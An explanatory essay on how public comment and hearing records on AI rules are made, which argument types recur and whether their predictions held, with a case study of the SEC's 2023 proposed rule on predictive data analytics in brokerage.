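# Arguments for and against AI-specific rules in regulatory comment records, and which proved accurate

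## How comment and hearing records are made, and what arguments they contain

When a government proposes a rule, the people it would bind and the people it would protect can usually support it, object to it or ask for changes. Their letters and testimony, together with officials' replies, form a public record. Such records exist for rules on artificial intelligence and on software that makes or influences decisions about people. They cover the tools that brokers use to steer investors, the models that banks rely on, hiring software in New York City, automated decisions in California, Colorado and the European Union, and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time).

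The letters in these records tend to repeat the same arguments. Opponents write that existing law already deals with the problem, that the definitions are too broad, that nobody could tell what compliance means, or that the cost will drive out new products. Supporters write that current law leaves people without a remedy, or that firms will evade the rule. Most of these arguments contain a prediction, and some of the rules are now old enough that the predictions can be checked. Checking them fairly requires knowing how the records are made, because the procedure affects what people put in their letters.

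### How a US agency makes a rule

Most federal records in the United States come from notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments, and must answer the significant ones before the rule is final. The basic procedure comes from section 553 of the 1946 *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text). It requires an agency to publish a notice that identifies its legal authority and the substance or subject of the rule, let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments", and issue the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Presidents and courts have added most of the other requirements.

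An agency can act only within the powers Congress has given it. Congress sometimes orders a particular rule, but more often agency staff choose which issues to take up, prompted by new technology, accidents, petitions or lawsuits, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). Staff may first test their ideas in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. Regulation Writers' *Regulatory Glossary* notes that the agency must still publish a full proposal before it can issue a final rule.

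Drafts of important rules then go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12866* (1993) set the terms of this review. It covers rules likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year and rules that raise novel legal or policy issues, among others. The order left out independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. In April 2025, OIRA issued guidance that extended White House approval to at least 20 boards, commissions and other agencies that Congress had made largely independent, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small business inside the government, three agencies must convene a small-business panel before they propose a rule with a major effect on small firms: the Consumer Financial Protection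 Bureau, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace-safety regulator OSHA. Through these panels, complaints about cost can reach the drafters before the public has seen a text.

The agency next publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with a preamble that explains its reasoning. It also opens a docket, the public file that holds the proposal, the comments and the agency's final documents. Anyone may comment. Comment periods usually run 30 to 60 days, and 180 or more for complicated rules. According to the Office of the Federal Register, an agency may not decide by counting the comments for and against a rule. It must base its conclusions on the facts, data and opinions in the record.

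The duty to answer comments probably shapes the letters more than any other part of the process. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin 2025) shows that this duty has little basis in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires an agency to consider comments but does not explicitly require it to reply. For decades judges treated silence on a serious objection as a sign that the agency had not reasoned properly. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described replying as a procedural duty under the Act itself. The duty covers only "significant" comments, which courts commonly define as those that are relevant and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted them. An agency may pass over a comment that is obscure, purely speculative, or buried in a long advocacy document.

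Judges do not always agree on which comments an agency must answer. Levin recounts two appeals over one Treasury rule on tax deductions for people who give up development rights in their land for conservation. A land conservancy had warned that a provision about sale proceeds might put donors off. The Eleventh Circuit held that Treasury's answer was too cursory, while the Sixth Circuit held that the comment was too general to need one. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a federal air-pollution plan because the EPA had not given a reasoned reply to criticism that the plan would stop being cost-effective once it covered fewer states. Four dissenting justices thought that only one comment had raised the point, and ambiguously at best.

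A comment letter is partly a legal document. A trade association that might sue later has reason to enter every plausible objection, including ones it privately doubts, and to attach figures so that nobody can dismiss them as speculation. So a prediction in a docket is weak evidence that its author believed it.

Once comments close, the agency can adopt the rule, drop it, or change it. Changes that follow naturally from the proposal can go straight into the final text, while major ones may require a new proposal and another round of comments. The agency answers the main criticisms in the preamble to the final rule. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 for the largest rules, and opponents can then ask a court to set it aside. Judges ask whether the agency followed the procedure, gave adequate reasons and had the legal power. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the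 Supreme Court told judges to use their own judgment on the question of legal power and stop deferring to an agency's reading merely because the statute is ambiguous.

*Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) explains that an agency must go through the same steps again to repeal a rule. A repeal therefore normally produces a second docket. The Act exempts interpretive rules and general statements of policy from the comment requirement, so a regulator can issue or withdraw guidance without inviting comments. An agency may also skip prior comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, often by issuing an interim final rule that takes effect at once and taking comments afterwards.

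Sources disagree somewhat about how far these exceptions have replaced the ordinary procedure. Hart-Curran and Kranz argue that the current administration has stretched them to reach quick, mostly deregulatory results. They cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which about 31% of final rules issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025 went without notice and comment. However, the GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that agencies cited good cause for about 71% of the major interim final rules it reviewed, in line with its earlier findings, and that use of the exception has returned to more typical levels since a peak in the pandemic. Both findings can be true, since the GAO measured frequency and Hart-Curran and Kranz are mainly concerned with the kinds of rule involved. Either way, some future repeals of AI rules may leave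 no comments to study.

### Requests for information, hearings, states and the EU

A request for information (RFI) is an agency's non-binding call for views before, or instead of, a proposed rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that most federal agencies post RFIs and proposed rules on the same public site, regulations.gov, where the two can look alike. The comments differ because an RFI has no draft text to criticize, so commenters argue about whether to regulate at all. The agency does not have to reply to them. Predictions made at this stage tend to be broad and therefore hard to check.

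Legislatures gather arguments through hearings, in which a committee invites witnesses to submit written testimony, speak for a few minutes and take questions. Legislators don't have to respond to the testimony, and a court will not strike down a statute because the committee ignored a good point. Bills also change quickly between a hearing and a vote, so testimony may concern a version that was never enacted. Much of the persuasion happens in private meetings that leave no public record.

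California's rulemaking leaves the fullest record. According to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Why do agencies adopt regulations?*, a state agency must allow at least 45 days for comment on its first draft. If it then makes substantial changes that readers could have foreseen from the original notice, it must open the changed text for comment for at least 15 more days, and it may do this repeatedly. The agency must respond to every timely comment on the proposal by explaining how it changed the text or why it refused. It has a year from the first notice to finish. The Office, a separate agency, then has 30 working days to approve or reject the rule. Readers can often follow an objection through several drafts and find the agency's reason for accepting or rejecting it.

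The European Commission consults before it drafts European Union legislation, usually by publishing a questionnaire that stays open for some weeks. It summarises the answers but, unlike American agencies, has no duty to respond to each significant point. It then sends its proposal to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, and they rewrite the text, often over years. Firms that answered the questionnaire were therefore predicting the effects of a law that had not yet been written.

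### The families of argument

The same arguments recur partly because the law on rulemaking gives commenters grounds for them. In Executive Order 12866, Clinton directed agencies to identify the problem, check whether existing law contributed to it, avoid duplicating other federal rules, consider incentives for innovation, weigh the option of not regulating, adopt a rule only if its benefits justify its costs, and write simply. A commenter who wants to stop a rule can object on each of these points. California's legislature made similar complaints about regulation in general in *Government Code section 11340*, as published by Public.Law. It found that the language of rules often confuses the people who must comply, that agencies had adopted rules without establishing a need for them, and that prescriptive standards had discouraged innovation.

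Nine types of argument cover most of what commenters write about AI rules. Supporters make the gap and loophole arguments, and opponents usually make the others. The examples are invented.

| Argument | Claim | Invented example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Existing law or guidance already covers the conduct, so a new rule adds only cost. | "Fraud law already forbids a chatbot to mislead a borrower." | The older rule covers the conduct, someone enforces it, and it stays in force. |
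| Overbreadth | A definition catches technologies or uses that do not pose the problem. | "Your definition of AI takes in our payroll spreadsheet." | The text does reach the harmless use, and enforcers would not read it more narrowly. |
| Vagueness | A regulated party cannot tell from the text what it must do. | "No manager can say when a score has 'substantially' influenced a decision." | Competent readers disagree about the meaning, and neither guidance nor practice settles it. |
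| Innovation cost | Compliance will reduce new products, investment or entry by small firms. | "Start-ups will leave the state sooner than pay for yearly audits." | The cost is large for the firms concerned, they cannot absorb it or pass it on, and they would otherwise have stayed. |
| Prematurity | The technology or the evidence of harm is too unsettled for a rule now. | "Wait until researchers agree on how to measure bias." | Waiting will reduce the uncertainty, and the harm in the meantime is small or reversible. |
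| Patchwork | Differing state or national rules cost more than one common rule. | "We will need fifty versions of one notice." | The rules differ in substance, and a firm cannot cheaply meet them all by following the strictest. |
| Authority | The agency lacks the legal power to adopt the rule. | "Congress told this agency to police advertising, and this is a rule about software design." | A court reading the statute for itself would agree. |
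| Gap | Existing law misses a specific conduct, or nobody can enforce it against that conduct. | "A tenant whom screening software rejects has no right to learn why." | No current law reaches the conduct in practice, and the new rule would. |
| Loophole | A narrow definition or a generous exemption lets firms avoid the rule. | "Vendors will hire a clerk to click 'approve' and call the system human-run." | Avoidance is cheap, and firms choose it. |

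The redundancy argument can fail even when an older law covers the conduct. Fraud law might cover a misleading chatbot, but regulators might never bring a case, or a later administration might withdraw the guidance that made the coverage clear. Commenters usually quote the older law to establish coverage, but don't show that it will be enforced or that the coverage will last. The patchwork argument can also be incomplete. It normally leads to a request for preemption, meaning a federal law or rule that overrides state law on the same subject. If Congress has no common rule ready, preemption replaces many rules with none, and the commenter needs a separate argument for having no rules.

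Opponents also tend to file several of these arguments in one letter, and some of them conflict. If existing law already requires the conduct, a new rule that repeats the requirement should cost little, unless the expense lies in the paperwork. A firm that calls the evidence of harm too thin to justify a rule cannot easily add that regulators already have that harm under control. Lawyers routinely argue in the alternative, so the contradiction is no sign of bad faith, but the arguments cannot all turn out to be right. Similarly, a supporter who calls a final rule too weak to work cannot consistently credit it later with closing the gap.

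California has turned several of these objections into legal tests that are more precise than the arguments in most letters. *OAL Review for Compliance with the Six Substantive Standards* (2023) explains how the California Office of Administrative Law reviews rules for authority, reference, consistency, clarity, nonduplication and necessity. Reviewers presume that a rule is unclear if a reader could reasonably and logically take it to have more than one meaning, or if it relies on undefined terms that the people directly affected would not generally know. On authority, they ordinarily accept the agency's citation of an empowering statute as conclusive unless a public comment challenges it, so one letter can change how the Office reviews a rule. Nonduplication is narrower than the redundancy argument. It mainly stops agencies from copying statutory wording into their rules, and an agency can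 satisfy it by citing the overlap and justifying it. A commenter who thinks fraud law is sufficient would do better to object under necessity, where the agency has to show by substantial evidence that it needs the rule to carry out the statute.

### Hirschman's three objections

Well before regulators received comments about algorithms, the economist Albert Hirschman noticed that arguments against reform take only a few forms. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, lectured on one of them, the perverse effect, and his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* added two others. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) defines a reform as perverse if it would worsen the problem it is meant to solve, futile if it would not reduce the problem, and a source of jeopardy if it would endanger some other goal, such as liberty or economic growth.

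The innovation-cost argument is a jeopardy claim that the rule puts growth at risk. A letter predicting that a duty to explain automated refusals will push firms back to hasty manual refusals would be a perversity claim. The redundancy argument resembles a futility claim, but Hirschman's futility theorists held that reform cannot change the natural order of things, whereas commenters who call a rule redundant believe an earlier reform has already done the job. The loophole argument is also a futility claim, but it comes from supporters who want a stronger text rather than withdrawal of the rule. Objections about authority and vagueness do not fit Hirschman's scheme because they concern the rule's legal quality more than its consequences.

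Soon after the book came out, Hirschman published a matching list in The American Prospect of three arguments that progressives overuse: that disaster is close and demands action whatever the consequences, that history is already moving toward the reform, and that the reform will strengthen earlier achievements without conflicting with them. He thought the claim of looming disaster was the easiest to give up. In AI dockets, the gap argument becomes a claim of looming disaster whenever a letter jumps from a missing legal remedy to a catastrophe without describing the steps between.

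The essay also gives an example of how to treat predictions. When US policymakers were considering whether to deduct child support automatically from absent fathers' wages, as Wisconsin already did, someone circulated a memorandum listing every conceivable bad result. Fathers might press for abortions, take undeclared jobs, or move to another state under a new identity. Hirschman thought the exercise worthwhile, but observed that one learns "very little about their likely incidence" from picturing such reactions. Many cost objections in comment letters are likewise lists of things firms could do in response to a rule. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* similarly concludes that evidence sometimes supports the three objections, but that they are often speculation.

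An objection that fits Hirschman's typology may still be correct. He admitted to writing the book partly as a polemic against the neoconservatives of the 1980s, and a reader can come away thinking that naming an objection refutes it. But he advised reformers to take hostile arguments seriously, because opponents are good at spotting a proposal's real dangers.

### Judging whether a prediction was accurate

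Suppose a trade group writes that a city's audit rule for tenant-screening software will push a third of small vendors out of the market within two years. There are four possible verdicts on that prediction.

The prediction is *borne out* if the rule takes effect in the form the group attacked, the city enforces it, and about a third of the vendors leave because of the audits. It is *partly borne out* if the direction is right but the size, timing or cause is wrong, for example if costs jump but only a few vendors leave. It is *not borne out* if the rule is enforced for two years and the vendors stay. It is *never tested* if the rule does not take effect, the city rewrites the relevant part first, nobody enforces it, or nobody counts vendors. The same standard applies to a tenants' group that promised fewer wrongful rejections. That promise is borne out only if the rule is in force and a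 fall in wrongful rejections is measured, so passing the rule is not enough.

Arguments that a rule is overbroad, vague or beyond the agency's authority are largely claims about its text, and an agency concession, a court ruling or many requests for clarification can settle them within months. Arguments about innovation costs and a patchwork of rules are forecasts about behaviour, so testing them requires data from before and after the rule takes effect.

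If an agency withdraws a proposed rule, predictions about the rule's costs have to be scored as untested, because nobody can tell whether those costs would have occurred. Opponents sometimes treat the withdrawal as proof that they were right, but agencies also drop proposals because an election has changed their leadership. Supporters can make the reverse mistake and call the warnings exaggerated because no damage followed.

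The other mistake is to treat a successful objection as a false alarm. Suppose a commenter complains that a definition of AI covers spreadsheets, and the agency adds an exception for them. Years later no accountant has been harmed, so the complaint looks mistaken, though it may have prevented the harm. Because the original text never took effect, its predicted effects were never tested. The agency's edit is decent but not conclusive evidence that officials accepted the commenter's reading of the text, because an agency may also give way to avoid a lawsuit or please a powerful industry, and, as Tran and colleagues note, studies conflict on how much comments change final rules.

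Some arguments can still be tested after a proposal is withdrawn, because regulators then have only existing law to rely on. If they use it against the conduct, that supports the opponents who called the new rule redundant, but if the conduct continues and no one can bring a case, that supports those who argued that there was a gap in the law.

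## Who comments on AI rules, what evidence they cite, and whether agencies respond

Individuals send most of the comments on federal AI proposals, but organisations send most of the long ones. In the fullest count, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for AI proposals and requests for information, and kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, in which the agency later published a response such as guidance or a report. Those dockets drew 13,698 comments. Individuals sent at least 8,327 of the 10,452 that were shorter than two pages. Removing these short comments, duplicates and files without usable text left 2,664.

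Many of the rejected comments came from mass-comment campaigns, in which an organisation drafts a letter and its supporters send it under their own names. Tran and colleagues print two almost identical letters, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small business. Both accuse OpenAI and Google of seeking special exemptions from copyright law.

### What evidence commenters cite

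Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the citations from the 2,664 longer comments. When they tested it on comments they had labelled by hand, about 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of those they had marked. More than half of the roughly 26,500 citations pointed to websites. The rest were research articles, government documents and legal sources.

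Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. They estimated that a business comment of average length contained about four citations. The table shows the other groups' estimates as multiples of the business estimate.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | no clear difference |
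| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | no clear difference |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | no clear difference | 3.3 |
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Trade associations cited law at more than three times the rate of businesses, although their members are largely businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms describe their experience while their associations make the legal case. This fits with what Holm and Goodwin (2025) observe in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, where they review research on who takes part in rulemaking. They find that organised interests tend to send massive submissions that look designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit.

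A prediction with few citations can still be accurate. A firm that forecasts its own compliance costs, for example, may rely on internal figures that have no public source. But outsiders cannot check such a forecast, and Tran and colleagues point out that citing so little is in tension with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

Commenters of every kind cited their own work. About 56% of 779 commenters did so at least once, and 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, so frequent self-citation was a practice of particular organisations more than of industry. Preprints (papers that had not yet passed peer review) made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research papers, against 39% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117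 citations.

Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen the range of policies under consideration. They base this on the number and variety of sources the groups cite. That seems too generous, since an advocacy group can cite forty sources that all support one policy. The researchers also did not record which policies the comments supported or how they used each source.

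The study also cannot show whether any of this evidence affected a rule, because many of the proceedings never led to regulation. It included only dockets in which the agency later published something, so it left out cases in which officials collected comments and then did nothing. Its model of evidence types lists only 26 of the 40 dockets, which suggests that some had no comments that passed the filters.

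### Individuals and companies on the 2025 AI Action Plan

In the largest comment record on AI, individuals and companies differed widely on what the subject was. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days and to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The White House science office issued a request for information on February 6, took comments until March 15 and published 10,068 of them in April. The plan came out on July 23 and is not legally binding.

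The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 comments from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals. It reported that nearly all the individuals raised copyright infringement in the training of AI models. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software to group letters by topic and found a similar split. Individuals wrote mainly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups were more concerned with how to develop it.

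Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort every comment. It assigned 16 to large technology companies, 249 to smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 to "civil society". The researchers discarded 485 as unserious, off topic or vague. Their civil society group is much wider than the one in Tran and colleagues' study, and includes individuals, universities, trade associations and big companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. The gap they report between industry and civil society is therefore partly a gap between technology companies and everyone else.

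They also read 45 of the submissions closely, and the company letters contain most of the usual arguments against rules. OpenAI warned of a "patchwork of regulations that risks bogging down innovation". The venture capital firm True Ventures made the innovation-cost argument, calling mandatory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". Another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, made a version of the prematurity argument, objecting to rules "based on speculative fear". On the other side, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights listed harms such as wrongful arrests and denied loans, and asked for legally enforceable bias audits.

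Microsoft and IBM favoured voluntary standards and documentation, while Meta wanted federal law to override state law. Anthropic asked the government to require safety tests from developers, including Anthropic, if evidence emerged that AI systems posed critical national security risks.

Karakanta and colleagues conclude that the final plan mostly reflects private-sector concerns about security, policy and development. The IAPP's comparison, which covers only the organisations, is more mixed. The plan took up their requests for AI education, data centers and energy, and cooperation between government and business. It left out copyright, a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses, though organisations had often raised all three. It also prioritised fighting "woke AI", which few of them had mentioned.

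None of this shows that company letters shaped the plan. The president had announced the aim of removing barriers before anyone could comment, so the administration and the companies may have agreed from the start. The comparison also depends on how the analyst groups the arguments. The IAPP lists the plan's pressure on states with restrictive AI rules among the themes that departed from the comments, yet Carvão and colleagues found many companies asking for federal preemption. The plan tells agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding some funds, which falls short of preemption but also discourages restrictive state rules.

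In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, asked for public comment on AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, counted 326 distinct comments, 241 of them from individuals and only 17 from non-profits. NTIA asked 52 questions, and most people answered one or two. Most commenters supported open models, but in a 2023 poll of 1,128 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models" and 47% opposed it. The two questions were worded differently, but the gap is a good reason not to treat comments as a sample of public opinion.

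Aaronson's main complaint is that NTIA's final report barely referred to the comments. That is a fair criticism of how the agency treated commenters, but weak evidence that they had no effect. In the report, NTIA found many benefits in open models, as most commenters had, and the agency's head had spoken publicly about lessons from the consultation.

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared that proceeding with two abroad. Colombia gave the public just over a week to comment on its AI roadmap, received 73 responses, mostly from academics, and published the final version six days after the deadline. Australia allowed two months, held roundtables and an online town hall, and received 510 submissions. The government's published reply linked particular suggestions to actions, including a temporary expert group on AI safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still judged that none of the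 three governments was responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, since they report that comments there influenced the expert group.

### Whether agencies change their rules

A request for information (RFI) has no draft rule to compare with a final one, so the better evidence on whether agencies respond to comments comes from ordinary rulemaking, mostly outside AI. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as the business share of comments rose. Earlier studies had found little sign of a bias toward business.

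The topic of a comment also affects how agencies respond. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often. Agencies gave their most detailed replies to objections about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed policy because of them. If AI rules follow the same pattern, comments that call a rule vague should lead to more changes than comments that challenge the agency's authority. That would not show that the vagueness arguments were more accurate, because agencies can reword a sentence easily.

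An agency's reply to a comment is a poor measure of the comment's influence. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which Tran and colleagues summarise, covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule did not change. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that officials cite objections to protect the rule in court while keeping their own policy, which makes sense because agencies must answer significant comments. This result is compatible with Yackee and Yackee's, since businesses could lose most of their arguments and still win more often than anyone else.

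In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) examined letters from members of Congress on rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed from 2010 to 2022. The Commission responded more to higher-quality letters, and no more to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to others. But Kinnard measured response by whether the final rule cited the letter, which does not show whether the letter changed the rule. Congress may also affect rules by limiting the influence of interest groups. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) found across 40 rules that congressional attention constrained this influence.

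Mass campaigns have the weakest record. Steven Balla and others have found that they have little measurable influence on final rules, and Tran and colleagues cite this research to explain why they removed form letters. Extra copies of a letter give an agency no new facts. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, also summarised by Tran and colleagues, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Organisers may also want to reach the elected officials who oversee the agency. *Policy Influence*, a study of lobbying coalitions, was designed to test whether campaigns work indirectly by drawing in these officials.

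### Capture or useful information

Some researchers see business success in rulemaking as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, make the broadest case that this is happening in AI. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to contentious readings of existing law, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The justifications that most often appeared alongside them were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

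These counts come from news articles, and reporters choose which events to cover and whom to quote. The counts therefore do not show how often companies use the same arguments in dockets, although the Action Plan letters show that they do use them there. Birhane and colleagues call their work descriptive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs. A more serious problem for judging predictions is that they treat "regulation stifles innovation" as a story that rationalises capture. It may be one, but a self-interested claim can still be true, and they did not test this one.

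Tran and colleagues partially test a narrower theory, called information capture, in which firms gain an advantage by overwhelming regulators with technical material. They find that business comments contain fewer citations than comments of the same length from any other kind of organisation, the opposite of what we would expect if firms did this through citations. The result doesn't cover private meetings, lobbying, testimony or the press, where companies have other advantages.

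The opposing view is that agencies need comments because firms know things that officials don't, such as how a product works or which routine software a definition would cover. If a rule changes after a business letter, the agency may simply have corrected a mistake. The former EPA officials' preference for data and the success of requests for clarification support this view. Tran and colleagues also note the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule matching one group's wishes does not prove that the group captured the agency. But firms have little reason to volunteer facts that hurt their case, and the people a system harms seldom have comparable data, so an agency could learn something true from every business comment and still get a one-sided picture.

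Yackee and Yackee's finding fits both readings, because each predicts that business comments will change rules. Telling them apart requires examining what the changes do. Suppose an agency narrows its definition of AI in response to the earlier complaint that it covers spreadsheets. If the new definition still covers the systems that caused concern, the firms gave the agency useful information. If it no longer covers those systems, the case for capture is much stronger, even if the complaint about spreadsheets was accurate.

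## The SEC's proposed rule on predictive analytics, 2023–2025

An earlier dispute over trading algorithms at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, ended much as this one did. In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have made many firms that trade by algorithm register, test their systems, and keep their source code where the CFTC or the Justice Department could inspect it without a subpoena. Firms fought the source-code provision hardest, because the code contains their trading strategies and they feared that an agency might leak it or lose it to hackers. In 2016 the CFTC offered to have its commissioners approve each demand for code, still without a subpoena, but the industry kept objecting. In 2020 the agency withdrew the proposal and adopted three short principles, which leave futures exchanges to write their own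 rules for preventing and containing disruptions from electronic trading. The source-code provision never took effect, so the firms' fear of leaks was never tested.

### What the SEC proposed

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was concerned about conflicts of interest in the software that brokers and investment advisers use with their customers. A broker that earns money on each trade benefits when customers trade more, even if the extra trading leaves them worse off. Software can learn which prompts lead a particular customer to trade, and can send prompts to a very large number of customers at once.

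In August 2021, months after small investors using apps such as Robinhood drove GameStop's share price up sharply, the SEC requested information about "digital engagement practices", meaning behavioural prompts, game-like features and similar designs. It received more than 2,300 comments, some through a short form for individual investors. On July 26, 2023, the commissioners voted 3–2 to propose a rule, according to Kiplinger's *SEC Sets Sights on Technologies That Encourage Excessive Trading*.

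The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) proposed almost identical rules for brokers and advisers. A firm that used a "covered technology" in an "investor interaction" would have had to look for conflicts of interest, testing the technology before launch, before any material change and periodically after that. It would then have had to determine whether any conflict put its own interest, or that of an associated person such as an employee, ahead of investors' interests, and "eliminate, or neutralize the effect of" any that did. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. Firms would also have had to write policies, review them every year and keep records of each step. The rules for brokers covered only retail customers, while those for advisers covered all clients, including institutions, and anyone who had invested in a fund they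 advised.

### Three tools under the definition

The proposed rule defined a covered technology as any "analytical, technological, or computational function", algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investment-related behaviour or outcomes. An investor interaction was almost any contact with an investor, including advertising and trading in the investor's account. The SEC excluded contact made solely to meet legal duties or to give clerical support, such as through a basic chatbot that passes customers to the right department.

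A retirement calculator on a broker's website, which projects how much a saver will have at 65, appears to meet both definitions because it forecasts an investment outcome and the broker provides it to an investor. The SEC exempted technology that purely informs people, but its example was a page showing the current balance and past performance, not a forecast. If the calculator's formula ignored the broker's profits, the firm would have found no conflict to eliminate, but it would still have had to test the calculator, record the test and describe the calculator in its written policies.

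The SEC said explicitly that a spreadsheet would be a covered technology if it used past correlations between business cycles and asset returns to recommend allocations. A firm that used a similar model to plan its own cash needs would have had no duties under the rule, because no investor was involved.

The proposed rule mainly targeted nudges in trading apps. If a model used revenue from extra trades as an input when choosing which customers to alert about a volatile stock, the firm would have had a conflict of interest by definition. It would have had to judge whether the alerts put its revenue ahead of customers' interests and, if so, change the model or the way it charged. A model trained only to increase clicks would have been harder to judge, because clicks may merely correlate with revenue, and the SEC expected firms to need more expensive tests for such models. The duty would have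 applied whether or not an alert amounted to a recommendation.

### Overbreadth and vagueness

When comments closed in October 2023, the SEC had nearly 100 written submissions, mostly from industry opponents, according to MacGregor, Ponchione and colleagues (2023) in *Using Technology to Benefit Markets and Investors*. Some of them work for SIFMA, the main trade association for US brokers and investment banks, and others for the law firm that helped prepare SIFMA's comment letter. Supporters included the law scholar James Fallows Tierney, who wrote with other specialists in retail financial advice, and Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

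Trade associations complained in a joint letter (2023) that the definition was "without discernible limits" and covered tools such as retirement calculators, research pages, news alerts and AI that transcribes client calls. SIFMA (2023) objected in its own letter that the rule would burden "countless uses of technology" with no rational relationship to the SEC's concerns. Commissioner Mark Uyeda, who opposed the proposal, suggested in his *Statement on the Proposals* (2023) that it might legally cover an abacus.

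Better Markets (2024) replied in March 2024 that the rule concerned only technologies that could create conflicts in dealings with investors, and did not cover "mundane technologies such as spreadsheets". The SEC's own spreadsheet example contradicts this. The opponents therefore described the rule's breadth more accurately than Better Markets did, although some of their examples were weak, such as call transcription, which neither forecasts nor guides an investment.

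Better Markets' mistake also lends some support to the vagueness argument. If a specialist group that favoured the rule could misjudge what it covered, a small adviser could too. The associations asked how a firm would know whether some future use of a technology would create a conflict, and the SEC largely answered that each firm should work this out for itself. Their complaint about the word "neutralize" was less persuasive. They cited a dictionary to argue that it means the same as "eliminate", but the SEC had distinguished removing a conflict directly, for example by changing how a firm charges, from stopping the software from acting on it.

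The SEC had deliberately worded the rule broadly so that it would still work as technology changed. It also asked commenters whether to limit the definition to predictive analytics and AI, or to tools that give advice or recommendations. Ordinary revisions could therefore have answered much of the objection that the rule was too broad. Uyeda suspected that the proposal was part of a pattern. He complained that the SEC had been putting "somewhat outlandish" elements into its proposals, which absorbed commenters' attention, and then adopting final rules whose details the public had never fully seen.

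### Redundancy and the recommendation gap

Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires a broker who recommends a security to a retail customer to act in that customer's best interest. The broker must disclose some conflicts and mitigate others. Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to serve the client's interest, that covers the whole relationship. SIFMA and the joint associations argued that these standards were already sufficient. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the proposal "entirely unworkable" and said the SEC had failed to consider the existing rules on recommendations.

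Better Markets answered that Regulation Best Interest applies only when there is a recommendation. A stock leaderboard or a lottery-like reward encourages people to trade in general without recommending a particular security, so the broker's duties under the regulation don't apply. The opponents' letters support this. In 2021 Robinhood told the SEC that Regulation Best Interest did not apply to its business model, in which customers direct their own trades. In 2023 the joint associations wrote that the proposal seemed to cover the same conduct as existing standards, except for fund investors and brokers' retail customers "engaged in self-directed trades", an exception that includes most of what trading apps do.

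Older rules reach some of this conduct. Fraud law always applies to brokers, and so do the fair-dealing and public-communication rules of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. In 2021 FINRA imposed a $70 million penalty on Robinhood, partly because the firm had done little to supervise the bots that approved customers for options trading. But the SEC pointed out that none of these rules applies Regulation Best Interest's conflict duties to a prompt that falls short of a recommendation.

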